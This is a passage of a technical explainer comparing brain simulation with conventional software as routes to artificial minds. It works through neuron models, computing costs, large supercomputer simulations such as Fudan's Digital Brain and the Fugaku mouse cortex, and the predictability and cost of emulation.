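# Brain simulation and conventional software as ways to build artificial minds: speed, predictability and control

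## What it means to simulate a brain, and what counts as conventional software

Engineers can build a machine that does what a brain does in two broad ways. They can compute the activity of the brain's cells, neuron by neuron, and let behaviour follow from it. They can also write ordinary software, or train it on examples, to perform the same functions by other means. Many projects mix the two, and the mix affects how fast the system runs, how well people can predict it and how easily they can inspect, correct or stop it. The choice matters in practice, partly because some authors have proposed emulated people as a safer kind of artificial intelligence than software built from scratch. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the evidence comes from smaller or coarser simulations: the brain of a fly, pieces of mouse cortex, and human-sized networks whose wiring is largely guesswork.

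### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its membrane holds a small voltage between the cell's inside and outside, and incoming signals push that voltage up or down. When the voltage rises past a critical value, the cell emits a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along an output fibre to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike changes the voltage of the next. Some synapses raise the receiving cell's voltage and others lower it, and each has its own strength. Brains learn through plasticity, meaning changes in the strength or layout of these connections. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

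A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ for the connections between them. The roadmap also supplied much of the vocabulary that the field still uses.

The simplest common model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter from the Swiss university in Lausanne, derives it from an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and because it insulates imperfectly, the charge slowly leaks away. In symbols:

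τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

V is the membrane voltage, V₀ the resting voltage to which it returns without input, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. Under a separate rule, when V reaches a threshold, the program records the time of the spike and resets V to a lower value. The model omits the spike's shape because a given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so only their timing can carry information.

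This is a point neuron, which has no spatial shape. More detailed models require far more computation because they divide the cell's branches into compartments, electrically coupled segments that each have their own voltage.

### One update by hand

Take a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a reset to −65 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. (Modellers pick such voltages by hand, as lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh point out.) Let a steady input current supply R · I = 20 millivolts. A computer cannot follow the voltage continuously, so it moves forward in short steps of length Δt:

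new V = V + (Δt/τ) × [−(V − V₀) + R · I]

With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, Δt/τ is 0.01. The cell starts at rest, so the leak term is zero and the bracket equals 20. The voltage rises by 0.2 millivolts, to −64.8. At the next step the leak reduces the bracket to 19.8, and the voltage rises by 0.198, to −64.602. Each rise is smaller than the last, but the voltage passes −50 at the 138th step. The program records a spike at 13.8 milliseconds and resets the voltage to −65.

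The exact solution of the equation crosses the threshold at 13.86 milliseconds, so the error is small. With a coarser step of 5 milliseconds, the same neuron goes from −65 to −55 to −50 millivolts and fires after 10 milliseconds, almost 4 milliseconds too early. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require a step short enough that rounding spike times to the nearest step does not disrupt the spikes' timing patterns.

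A neuron-level simulation is a program that computes the electrical state of each model neuron over time and passes signals between neurons. Whenever one neuron spikes, the program adds the strength of each outgoing synapse to the input current of the neuron at the other end, so the input current in a network varies. The program then advances the clock and updates everything again.

### Time steps and the slowdown factor

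Brain simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a thorough recent survey of the field. The program updates every neuron at every step, even if nothing has happened to it, so each neuron needs 10,000 updates per simulated second. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that makes 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates per simulated second, not counting the work of delivering spikes.

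Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the whole cost of one simulated second:

cost = (update cost × N/Δt) + (delivery cost × F × N × p)

If a neuron fires one spike per second and has 10,000 synapses, a simulation with a 0.1 millisecond time step must perform 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries for that neuron for each second of simulated time. Updating a neuron takes more computation than delivering a spike, so updates account for most of the work, and halving the time step nearly doubles the total computation.

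An event-driven program tries to avoid the waste by skipping from one spike to the next. In the roadmap's example this saves little, because a cell with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a much larger saving, of a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The two estimates count synapse updates differently. The roadmap's formula counts an update only when a spike arrives, whereas the 2025 estimates for clock-driven programs count an update of every synapse at every step, and synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one.

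The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 is real time. Sandberg and Bostrom collected examples from the machines of their day. A network of 22 million six-compartment neurons on an IBM supercomputer took 5,942 seconds per simulated second. A network of eight million much simpler neurons, running on 4,096 processors, had a factor of about 10. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. It took 50 days, a factor of roughly 4.3 million. His program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, which made the method ill suited to copying an actual brain.

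A slowdown factor therefore depends on both the model and the machine, and arithmetic speed is only part of the machine's effect. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for simulating mammal-sized brains. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold.

### Simulation, emulation and conventional software

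The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, without reproducing the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains and defined it formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), and its output depends on x. A program simulates the system if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A brain emulation is therefore a model meant to reproduce the brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

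Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction strictly, and so use "simulation" more narrowly than most neuroscientists do, to mean a model that matches outputs without necessarily matching what caused them. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the stored memory or report that there is none.

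A neuron-level simulation can fall well short of emulation. For example, a million integrate-and-fire cells with random wiring are a neuron-level simulation, but they don't reproduce any particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the capacity for plasticity. They treat whether a model qualifies as an emulation at all separately from how faithful it is. Asimov Press lists fewer requirements: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuron cells and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model meets all of them. Models often omit plasticity, and a brain model without synaptic change could not form long-term memories.

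A conventional component performs a function with ordinary code or a trained network, without simulating biological neurons. Trained "neural networks" count as conventional because their units add up weighted inputs and pass on a number, usually without modelling membranes, spikes or millisecond timing. They descend from a 1943 abstraction of the neuron, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the link to real biology "somewhat tenuous". Asimov Press compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly with engines and a metal frame, without feathers or muscles.

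A surrogate is a network trained to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a slower model or of recorded tissue. It is a conventional software component even when it stands in for a neuron. A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of software modules, such as memory, perception and action selection, meant to reproduce human cognition. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain. Some authors call it neuromorphic AI, a name easily confused with neuromorphic hardware, which means chips designed to run spiking neurons efficiently.

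A single system can combine emulation and conventional software. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different parts. In their example, one computer emulates another. If a program only needs the result of a calculation, the host computer can do the calculation directly, but reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the electronics. Experiments would have to determine which parts of a brain can be replaced by direct calculation and which need a detailed model.

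### How much computing a human brain would need

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted brain models into eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum states. For most levels, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations each requires and by the steps per second. The table gives their totals for simulating a human brain in real time. The last column converts each total into time on El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The conversion generously assumes that memory access never slows the computer down.

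| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Computing time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Under a millisecond |
| 4 | Individual spikes and synapse states | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | 10²² | 1.6 hours |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 67 days |
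| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 1.8 years |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 18 years |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes sit | 10³⁰ | 18,000 years |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | About 2 × 10¹⁷ years |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. That covers levels 3 to 9 but leaves out level 10, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above the top of the range. Levels 1, 2 and 11 have question marks instead of totals. The roadmap also prints the wrong total for level 4. It gives 10¹⁸, but its inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the product would be 10²⁰.

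Errors of that size matter little compared with the differences between the rows, which reflect ignorance about biology. To stop at a given level of detail, a modeller must assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that finer processes affect larger ones only through a few summary quantities. This holds for lasers, whose light physicists can predict without following every atom, but not for turbulent fluids. If a handful of numbers per synapse captures all the effects of its chemistry on the network, level 4 or 5 may be enough. If the positions of individual protein complexes matter, the computation required rises by a factor of a hundred million or more. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists at any level.

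In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants generally put the required detail at levels 4 to 6, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements radically uncertain, because the required level of detail is still unknown. Sandberg (2016) argued in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that energy estimates for brain-like computers can give "any answer you want", depending on how many operations per second are assumed. He had himself used 10²² to 10²⁵ operations per second to be on the safe side.

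Lower figures are often estimates of something other than the computation needed to simulate a brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts a figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second from a 2020 survey by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. That figure is an estimate of the computation needed for brain-like competence, which a system could have without reproducing the neurons of any actual brain.

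### Four questions about predictability and control

Speed is comparatively easy to compare across systems. Predictability, meaning how well people can say in advance what a system will do from its design, its specification or its past behaviour, is harder to pin down. So is control, people's ability to inspect, limit, correct, reset or stop a system. Both words cover several properties that can come apart, and it helps to ask about them one at a time:

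- Does the same input give the same run?
- Can people foresee the behaviour from the design?
- Can they read what is going on inside?
- Can they correct a fault without breaking the rest?

Repeating a simulation run is mostly an engineering problem. A program will produce the same spikes if it starts from the same stored state, receives the same inputs, reuses any saved random numbers and performs the same operations in the same order. Matching a living brain is much harder. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, so small initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. They therefore require only that an emulation behave in a way the original might have, given the same noise.

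Even a perfectly repeatable program can surprise its builders. The steady firing of the single neuron worked out above follows from its equation, but nobody can tell just by inspecting that equation how billions of coupled cells will behave. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it an advantage of emulation that builders need to understand only the parts and their local rules, even if they never understand how intelligence arises from them. That makes the project more feasible but its product harder to predict. Hand-written code usually comes with a specification of what it should do, but a trained network does not have one in the same sense, so people mostly learn what it does by testing it, as they would with an emulation. Testing a slow emulation could take very long, since at a slowdown factor of 5,942, observing one day of simulated behaviour takes about sixteen years.

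The internal state of any simulation is far easier to access than that of a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no recording method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. An engineer can print out every voltage in a simulation, but may still not understand what the voltages mean. A reader can learn something from a variable labelled "current goal" in a hand-written module that they couldn't learn from a list of 86 billion voltages, and the weights of a trained network are about as opaque as the voltages.

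Repairing a fault depends on being able to locate it. If a software module has a defined job and defined inputs and outputs, an engineer can replace it and test the replacement alone. In a neuron model, quite different sets of parameters can produce nearly the same output, a problem that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in fitting models to recordings. A wrong output may therefore not reveal which parameter to change. Engineers can stop either kind of system or restore an earlier saved state, but the restored copy still contains any fault it had when it was saved.

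## Two supercomputer simulations: 86 billion simple neurons and 9 million detailed ones

The builders of a large brain simulation have to trade off the number of neurons against the detail of each one. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, using point neurons with only a handful of equations each. A team led by researchers in Japan simulated about nine million neurons, enough for the cortex of a mouse, and included each neuron's branches. Both simulations took at least half a minute to compute each second of brain activity. Both also generate their wiring from averages and cannot learn, so neither is an emulation.

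### A human-sized network built from one man's scans

Lu, Du and colleagues call the Fudan system the Digital Brain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024). Its 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons run on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The system is modeled on the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author, which the group scanned by magnetic resonance.

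Such a scan cannot show single neurons, so Lu and colleagues divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, each 3 millimetres across, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a different kind of scan, which traces bundles of fibres between regions, to estimate how likely neurons in one cube are to connect to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random, using those probabilities. Inside each cube of cortex, it followed a circuit diagram that comes mostly from the visual cortex of cats. The network therefore resembles Feng's brain at the scale of millimetres, but its finer wiring is a guess about brains in general.

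The model's neurons also have fewer connections than real ones. A cortical neuron in the model receives 1,000 inputs on average, compared with up to 10,000 in a human brain, and the 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum receive 100 each. These inputs add up to about 23.9 trillion connections, but Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses. The program stores two strengths for each connection, one for a fast type of receptor and one for a slow type, so the reported figure is probably the number of strengths. Their total of 49.52 trillion parameters fits this reading, because it equals 47.8 trillion plus 20 settings for each neuron.

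How fast the simulation runs depends on how busy the network is. The group adjusted the excitatory synapses until the neurons fired about 7, 15 or 30 times a second on average. One simulated second then took 65, 78.8 or 118.8 seconds of computing. A straight line through the end points splits the cost roughly as follows:

computing time ≈ 49 seconds + 2.3 seconds × mean firing rate in hertz

This is a rough estimate from three rounded firing rates, and it overshoots the middle measurement by about 5 seconds. Still, it indicates that the program spends about 49 seconds on work it does even when the network is nearly silent, and that the rest of the time grows with the number of spikes. The fixed part is three-quarters of the total at 7 hertz and about two-fifths at 30 hertz.

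Learning how such a system behaves by watching it would be slow. Even at the fastest of the three speeds, simulating one day would take 65 days on all 14,012 GPUs.

### Where the time goes

The Digital Brain advances in steps of 1 millisecond, so at 7 hertz each step takes about 65 milliseconds. Within a step, the following happens:

1. Each GPU reads the state of its neurons from memory (about six million of them on average), adds some random noise, computes the new voltages and lists the neurons that have fired.
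2. The GPU copies this list to the ordinary processor of its host computer. Meanwhile it adds up the effects of spikes that pass between neurons on the same GPU.
3. The host processor packs the spikes into messages and sends them to the other computers.
4. The GPU waits for the spikes from elsewhere, looks up which of its own neurons they reach, and adds their effects to those neurons' input currents.
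5. When every GPU has finished, the program starts the next step.

The arithmetic is a small part of this. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier technical account of the same run, gives the measured speed of each stage. Each GPU can in theory perform about 9 trillion operations per second. It performed 54 billion while updating voltages, or 0.6% of that maximum, and reached 1.7% in the busiest stage. While adding up the effects of individual spikes, it performed only 2 to 3 billion, or about 0.03%.

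The reason is that delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but many memory reads and writes. The GPU has to find the spiking neuron's list of connections. For each connection, it reads the strength and the target neuron's current, adds the two and writes the result back. Memory hardware works best when the program uses neighbouring values together, because it fetches them in blocks. A spike's targets are scattered across memory, so most of each block goes unused.

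A rough calculation shows how much waiting this involves. One extra hertz means 86 billion more spikes per simulated second. At an average of some 280 connections per neuron, that makes 24 trillion deliveries, and by the line above they cost about 2.3 seconds. Each GPU therefore makes around 730 million deliveries per second. In the time that one delivery takes, its arithmetic units could have performed about 12,000 operations. (The 2.3 seconds also include the time to send spikes between computers, so memory is not to blame for all of it.)

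Sending the spikes is also inefficient, because the messages are small and numerous. In a later human-scale run, described below, the average message held 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so a message of average size uses about 4% of the link's capacity. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half. They also arranged the GPUs in groups and passed messages between groups through a bridge GPU, so each GPU exchanged messages with far fewer others.

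Finally, all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest one, which took 1.14 and 1.59 times as long as the average GPU in two smaller tests. Uneven wiring makes this worse. An artificial network in which each cube connected only to two neighbours ran much faster than the brain-like network, although both had the same number of neurons, inputs and GPUs. Lu and colleagues say the structure of the brain is at odds with the design of general-purpose supercomputers, which suit regular and evenly balanced problems.

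### Clock-driven and event-driven updating

The Digital Brain combines clock-driven and event-driven updating. At every step it updates all neurons, which takes a fixed amount of computation. It then goes through the list of neurons that have just fired and delivers spikes only to their targets, so this part of the computation grows as more neurons fire.

For synapses the event-driven rule works well, because nothing unpredictable happens to them between spikes. In a simple model the current that a spike causes just decays:

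I(t) = I(t₀) · e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)

Suppose τ is 5 milliseconds and the next spike comes 40 milliseconds later. A clock-driven program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates the current 400 times. An event-driven program computes the exact decay factor, e⁻⁸ (about 0.0003), once.

By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a richer synapse model, in which recent use briefly changes the synapse's strength, needs 80,000 operations per simulated second if the program updates it at every time step. One event-driven update of the same synapse takes about 100 operations, mostly to compute three exponentials. If the sending neuron fires once a second, the event-driven method needs 800 times fewer operations. It would lose its advantage only at 800 spikes a second.

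Skipping updates saves much less work for neurons than for synapses, because spikes reach neurons so often. In the Digital Brain, each neuron also receives fresh noise at every step, and in more detailed neuron models, no simple formula gives the voltage between spikes. A program with event-driven synapses therefore still has to update its neurons by the clock, which limits how much computing time it can save. Performing 800 times fewer operations also doesn't make a program 800 times faster, because a clock-driven program reads memory in order, which hardware does well, while an event-driven program has to access scattered addresses.

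Longer time steps also make a simulation faster but less accurate. Lu and colleagues tested their 1-millisecond step against a 1-microsecond step in a network of 1,000 neurons. The voltages differed by around 5% over one simulated second, and they note that such errors tend to grow in longer runs. They rank the Digital Brain ahead of earlier large simulations for speed, but many of those used 0.1-millisecond steps and so updated each neuron ten times as often per simulated second. For example, a 2019 run on Japan's K computer simulated 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses in 0.1-millisecond steps, and took 322 seconds per simulated second.

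The code does at least compute what its developers intended. They placed a small, separate network inside the large one and ran the same small network on ordinary processors. Over one simulated second, the spike times agreed to the millisecond and the voltages to within one part in 10,000. This agreement bears on the first of the four questions about predictability, whether the same input gives the same run, but it doesn't show whether a brain would behave that way.

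### More connections, and a plan for JUPITER

*CerebroSim*, a September 2026 preprint by Feng, Lyu and colleagues, describes a run with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, more synapses than the Digital Brain, which previously had the most of any network of its size. The run used 18,432 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer, on LineShine in Shenzhen. On each machine size they tested, the core computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, and communication added more time, especially on larger machines. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain time that covers, so nobody can calculate a slowdown factor.

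The preprint's additions on memory and communication are more useful. In a brain, a spike takes time to travel along its fibre. The Digital Brain leaves these delays out, so every spike has to reach its target before the next step can finish. Feng and colleagues include them. A spike in their network is due an average of 76 steps after it leaves, so the program can send it while the processors work on something else. The whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster this way than with standard methods of sending spikes.

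The program can save memory by discarding its synapses and regenerating them whenever a neuron fires, using the same starting number for a random number generator. In a test on a small part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration works only because the synapses are random and never change. It therefore cannot handle learning and, like Izhikevich's 2005 method, cannot copy a particular brain.

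Even with this much engineering, the processors spent most of their time not doing arithmetic. The run sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of those 18,432 nodes.

Researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany plan a simulation the size of the human cortex on their new supercomputer, JUPITER. In preparation, by the end of 2025 they had tested code that builds and runs large spiking networks across thousands of GPUs, but they had not yet run the full-scale simulation.

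### Nine million detailed neurons on Fugaku

In November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran about 32 times slower than real time. It was faster than the Digital Brain but had roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons. Feng and colleagues report that the machine had 145,728 nodes, so each node handled about 62 neurons, compared with six million for one Fudan GPU.

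The difference lies in how much there is to compute for each cell. An integrate-and-fire neuron has one voltage and a rule that says when it has fired. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which dates from 1952, there is no such rule. The spike comes out of the equations for the cell's ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane:

C · dV/dt = −g_L(V − E_L) − g_Na · m³h · (V − E_Na) − g_K · n⁴ · (V − E_K) + I

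C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the leak, the sodium current and the potassium current. Each g is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, and each E is the voltage at which it stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels are open. Each follows its own equation, and its rate of change depends on the voltage. In a spike, a rise in voltage quickly opens sodium channels, which push the voltage up further. The sodium channels then close while potassium channels open and bring the voltage back down.

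A multi-compartment model, like the one used for the Fugaku neurons, solves equations of this type for many segments of the cell at once. Current also flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. As a result, two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect than they would on separate branches, a difference that a point neuron cannot reproduce.

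The cost rises steeply with each addition:

| Neuron model | Operations per simulated millisecond | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms step | 5 | Counting the steps of the update formula |
| Integrate-and-fire, 0.1 ms step | 50 | The same, ten times over |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | A count by Izhikevich from 2004 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
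| Mouse neuron on Fugaku, with its synapses | About 26 million | Rough arithmetic |

The rows come from different people, who count operations differently. By Izhikevich's count, for example, five compartments should take 6,000 operations rather than 3,450. The last row is Fugaku's estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, multiplied by 32 seconds and divided by the number of neurons. This assumes that the speed and the time describe the same run, and it includes the work for nearly 3,000 synapses per neuron. The result could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, a detailed neuron takes hundreds of thousands of times as many operations as a simple one, which is why simulating nine million of them can take a whole supercomputer.

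A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as this model. A simulation of it at the same level of detail on the same machine would run around 300,000 times slower than real time, so one simulated second would take three and a half days. This estimate ignores that such a network would not fit into Fugaku's memory.

### What the simulations leave out, and how far biology confirms them

Neither the Digital Brain nor the mouse cortex includes plasticity, so nothing that happens in a run changes the network afterwards. Feng and colleagues also leave it out, explaining that biologists do not know enough about plasticity to set its parameters across a whole brain. The simulations also lack neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond, for example with alertness or reward. The wiring in each is statistical, meaning that the connections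 have realistic averages but were not traced in an individual brain.

The mouse model draws on data from many animals, so there is no particular mouse whose behaviour it should reproduce. This limits what a test could establish. Kuriyama and colleagues mainly showed that software can run this many detailed cells at a usable speed.

Lu and colleagues compared their network with Feng's brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They used a standard model to convert the simulated firing in each cube into the blood signal a scanner would record. For Feng's brain at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

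That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the group had fitted the model to the same signal. At each new scan image, 0.8 seconds apart, its algorithm compared the simulation with the scan and adjusted the synaptic strengths to reduce the difference. A model with so many adjustable strengths can follow almost any slow signal. The group also did this fitting on a smaller network, with 200 million neurons and about 100 connections each. For the 86-billion-neuron version, the program drew synaptic strengths from the distributions found in the smaller network.

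In a second experiment, Feng looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant he found each one, from 0 to 10. The group fitted only the input to the primary visual cortex and left the other regions as they were in the resting state. Agreement in the fitted region exceeded 0.98. Across the whole brain it averaged 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem. The group then took a formula that predicts Feng's ratings from his real brain activity and applied it to the simulated activity. Over 30 trials, the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.575.

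So activity spreads through the network partly as it does in the real brain, and the model was not fitted to produce this resemblance. But the input came from scans of Feng's own visual cortex during the same trials, and may already have partly reflected how he felt about the pictures. The test is also coarse. A cube of cortex in the model holds about 830,000 neurons on average, and a scan every 0.8 seconds can't show the timing of individual spikes. Very different patterns of spikes could give the same blood signal. Lu and colleagues write that the fit to these signals is limited evidence of the model's value for neuroscience.

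Feng and colleagues show spikes from 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the CerebroSim network, and describe the epileptic activity as more clustered and irregular. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scans.

Researchers can set the average firing rate of 86 billion neurons with a few synaptic parameters, as the Fudan group did for its timings, or inject a current into any region. But no setting corresponds to a memory, a preference or a skill, and there's no evidence that the simulated networks contain any of these.

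### The price of a real-time human emulation

According to an estimate posted on an online forum in 2026, running a human brain in real time at a reasonable level of detail would take about 20,000 H100-class GPUs (a type that Nvidia introduced in 2022), which would rent for about $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to about five times real time. Nobody has reviewed the estimate. Its author drafted it with an AI model and says that the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic, are mostly the model's work. The estimate is still worth redoing because it states its assumptions clearly enough for others to check.

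The estimate starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses with short-term changes in strength. With a clock-driven program, the cost of one simulated second is:

- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷
- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

An H100 GPU performs at most 67 trillion operations per second of the kind a brain simulation can use, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 GPUs. Reading the synapse data from memory would take 9 million, because the simulation would read 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times per second. That comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second, and each GPU can read 3 trillion.

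Event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives, remove most of this computing. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the neurons account for nearly all the computing. Memory for the synapses then becomes the limit. At 32 bytes each, including room for learning, 170 trillion synapses take up 5.4 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). Storing some numbers at lower precision reduces the estimate to 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to 2.

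The sums are right until the last step. Two petabytes fill 25,000 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each, not 20,000, which raises the cost to $50,000 an hour at the assumed $2 per GPU per hour. Nobody has shown that a simulated brain would still work after losing so many of its synapses. If none are deleted, the network needs about 44,000 GPUs and costs $88,000 an hour. By comparison, Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 LineShine nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes, to run 100 trillion synapses that could not learn.

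The claim about speed looks weaker. With 20,000 GPUs, each would have to update 4.3 million neurons at every 0.1-millisecond step. This would take 11 microseconds at the chip's theoretical maximum speed for low-precision numbers. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, so the GPUs would have to sustain more than half of their maximum speed. The Fudan and LineShine simulations achieved around 1%. At that rate, a step would take over a millisecond, and the emulation would run about eleven times slower than real time. The detailed neurons should achieve a higher percentage, since they need more arithmetic for each value that the chip fetches, but nobody has measured how much higher on a network of this size.

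Memory traffic rules out the factor of five even on the estimate's own assumptions. The 97 trillion or so synapses left after the deletion generate about 6 petabytes of traffic per simulated second, at one spike per second and 64 bytes per delivery. In theory, 25,000 GPUs can move 75 petabytes per second, but by the estimate's own figures, scattered access would reach only 10% to 30% of that, or 7.5 to 22.5 petabytes. The emulation could then run at 1.2 to 3.6 times real time. At three spikes per second, the estimate's more cautious average, the range falls to 0.4 to 1.2 times real time.

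The Digital Brain needed 65 milliseconds for each step, whereas a real-time emulation with 0.1-millisecond steps would have to finish each one 650 times faster. An H100 is about seven times faster at arithmetic than the Fudan GPUs and three to four times faster at reading memory, so better chips would close only a small part of the gap. The estimate gives the speed of the Fudan run as 1/120 of real time, which is the slowest of the three published figures and was measured at a firing rate of 30 hertz. At 7 hertz the run reached 1/65, and the line fitted above suggests about 1/51 at the one spike per second that the estimate assumes for its own emulation.

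Five compartments may not be enough, and specialists' estimates of what is needed differ by many orders of magnitude. The estimate also considers only GPUs, not neuromorphic chips. Surrogates could reduce the computation needed if they reproduce parts of a brain faithfully, but the estimate's author could not say by how much.

The estimate then compares the cost of emulation with that of other ways to do mental work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour and runs at one to five times real time, an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as the professional's. With the corrected figures of $50,000 an hour and 0.4 to 3.6 times real time, it would cost about 70 to 600 times as much.

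The emulation compares even worse with conventional AI. If one running copy of a large language model occupies 8 to 16 GPUs, 20,000 GPUs can run 1,250 to 2,500 copies at once. Even if future models need 100 GPUs each, the same GPUs could run 200 copies. By the same estimate, a language model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. However, this compares a commercial price per word with the rent of a whole computer. All these ratios depend on prices and models that change quickly. But even if the emulation cost a tenth as much as estimated, it would still be several times more expensive than the professional, so anyone who wanted to run one would need a reason other than cheap labour.

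## One small cortical circuit timed on different machines

Machines can be compared fairly only if they run the same model. Since 2018, many groups have used a network of 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses, which represents the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The time needed to simulate one second of its activity has fallen from several seconds to 44 milliseconds. Part of the gain comes from neuromorphic hardware and other specialised chips, which are fast partly because they restrict what a model can contain. Some of these chips also make a simulation harder to inspect.

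### The circuit and why it became the test

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann proposed the circuit in 2014. It has four layers, each with one population of excitatory neurons, which raise the voltage of the cells they reach, and one of inhibitory neurons, which lower it. All the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells. Measurements from rats and cats supply the probability of a connection between any two populations, and the program draws the individual connections at random. Random spikes or a steady current stand in for input from the rest of the brain. The circuit produces irregular background firing at about three spikes per neuron per second, with realistic differences between the populations, but it doesn't see, remember or learn anything.

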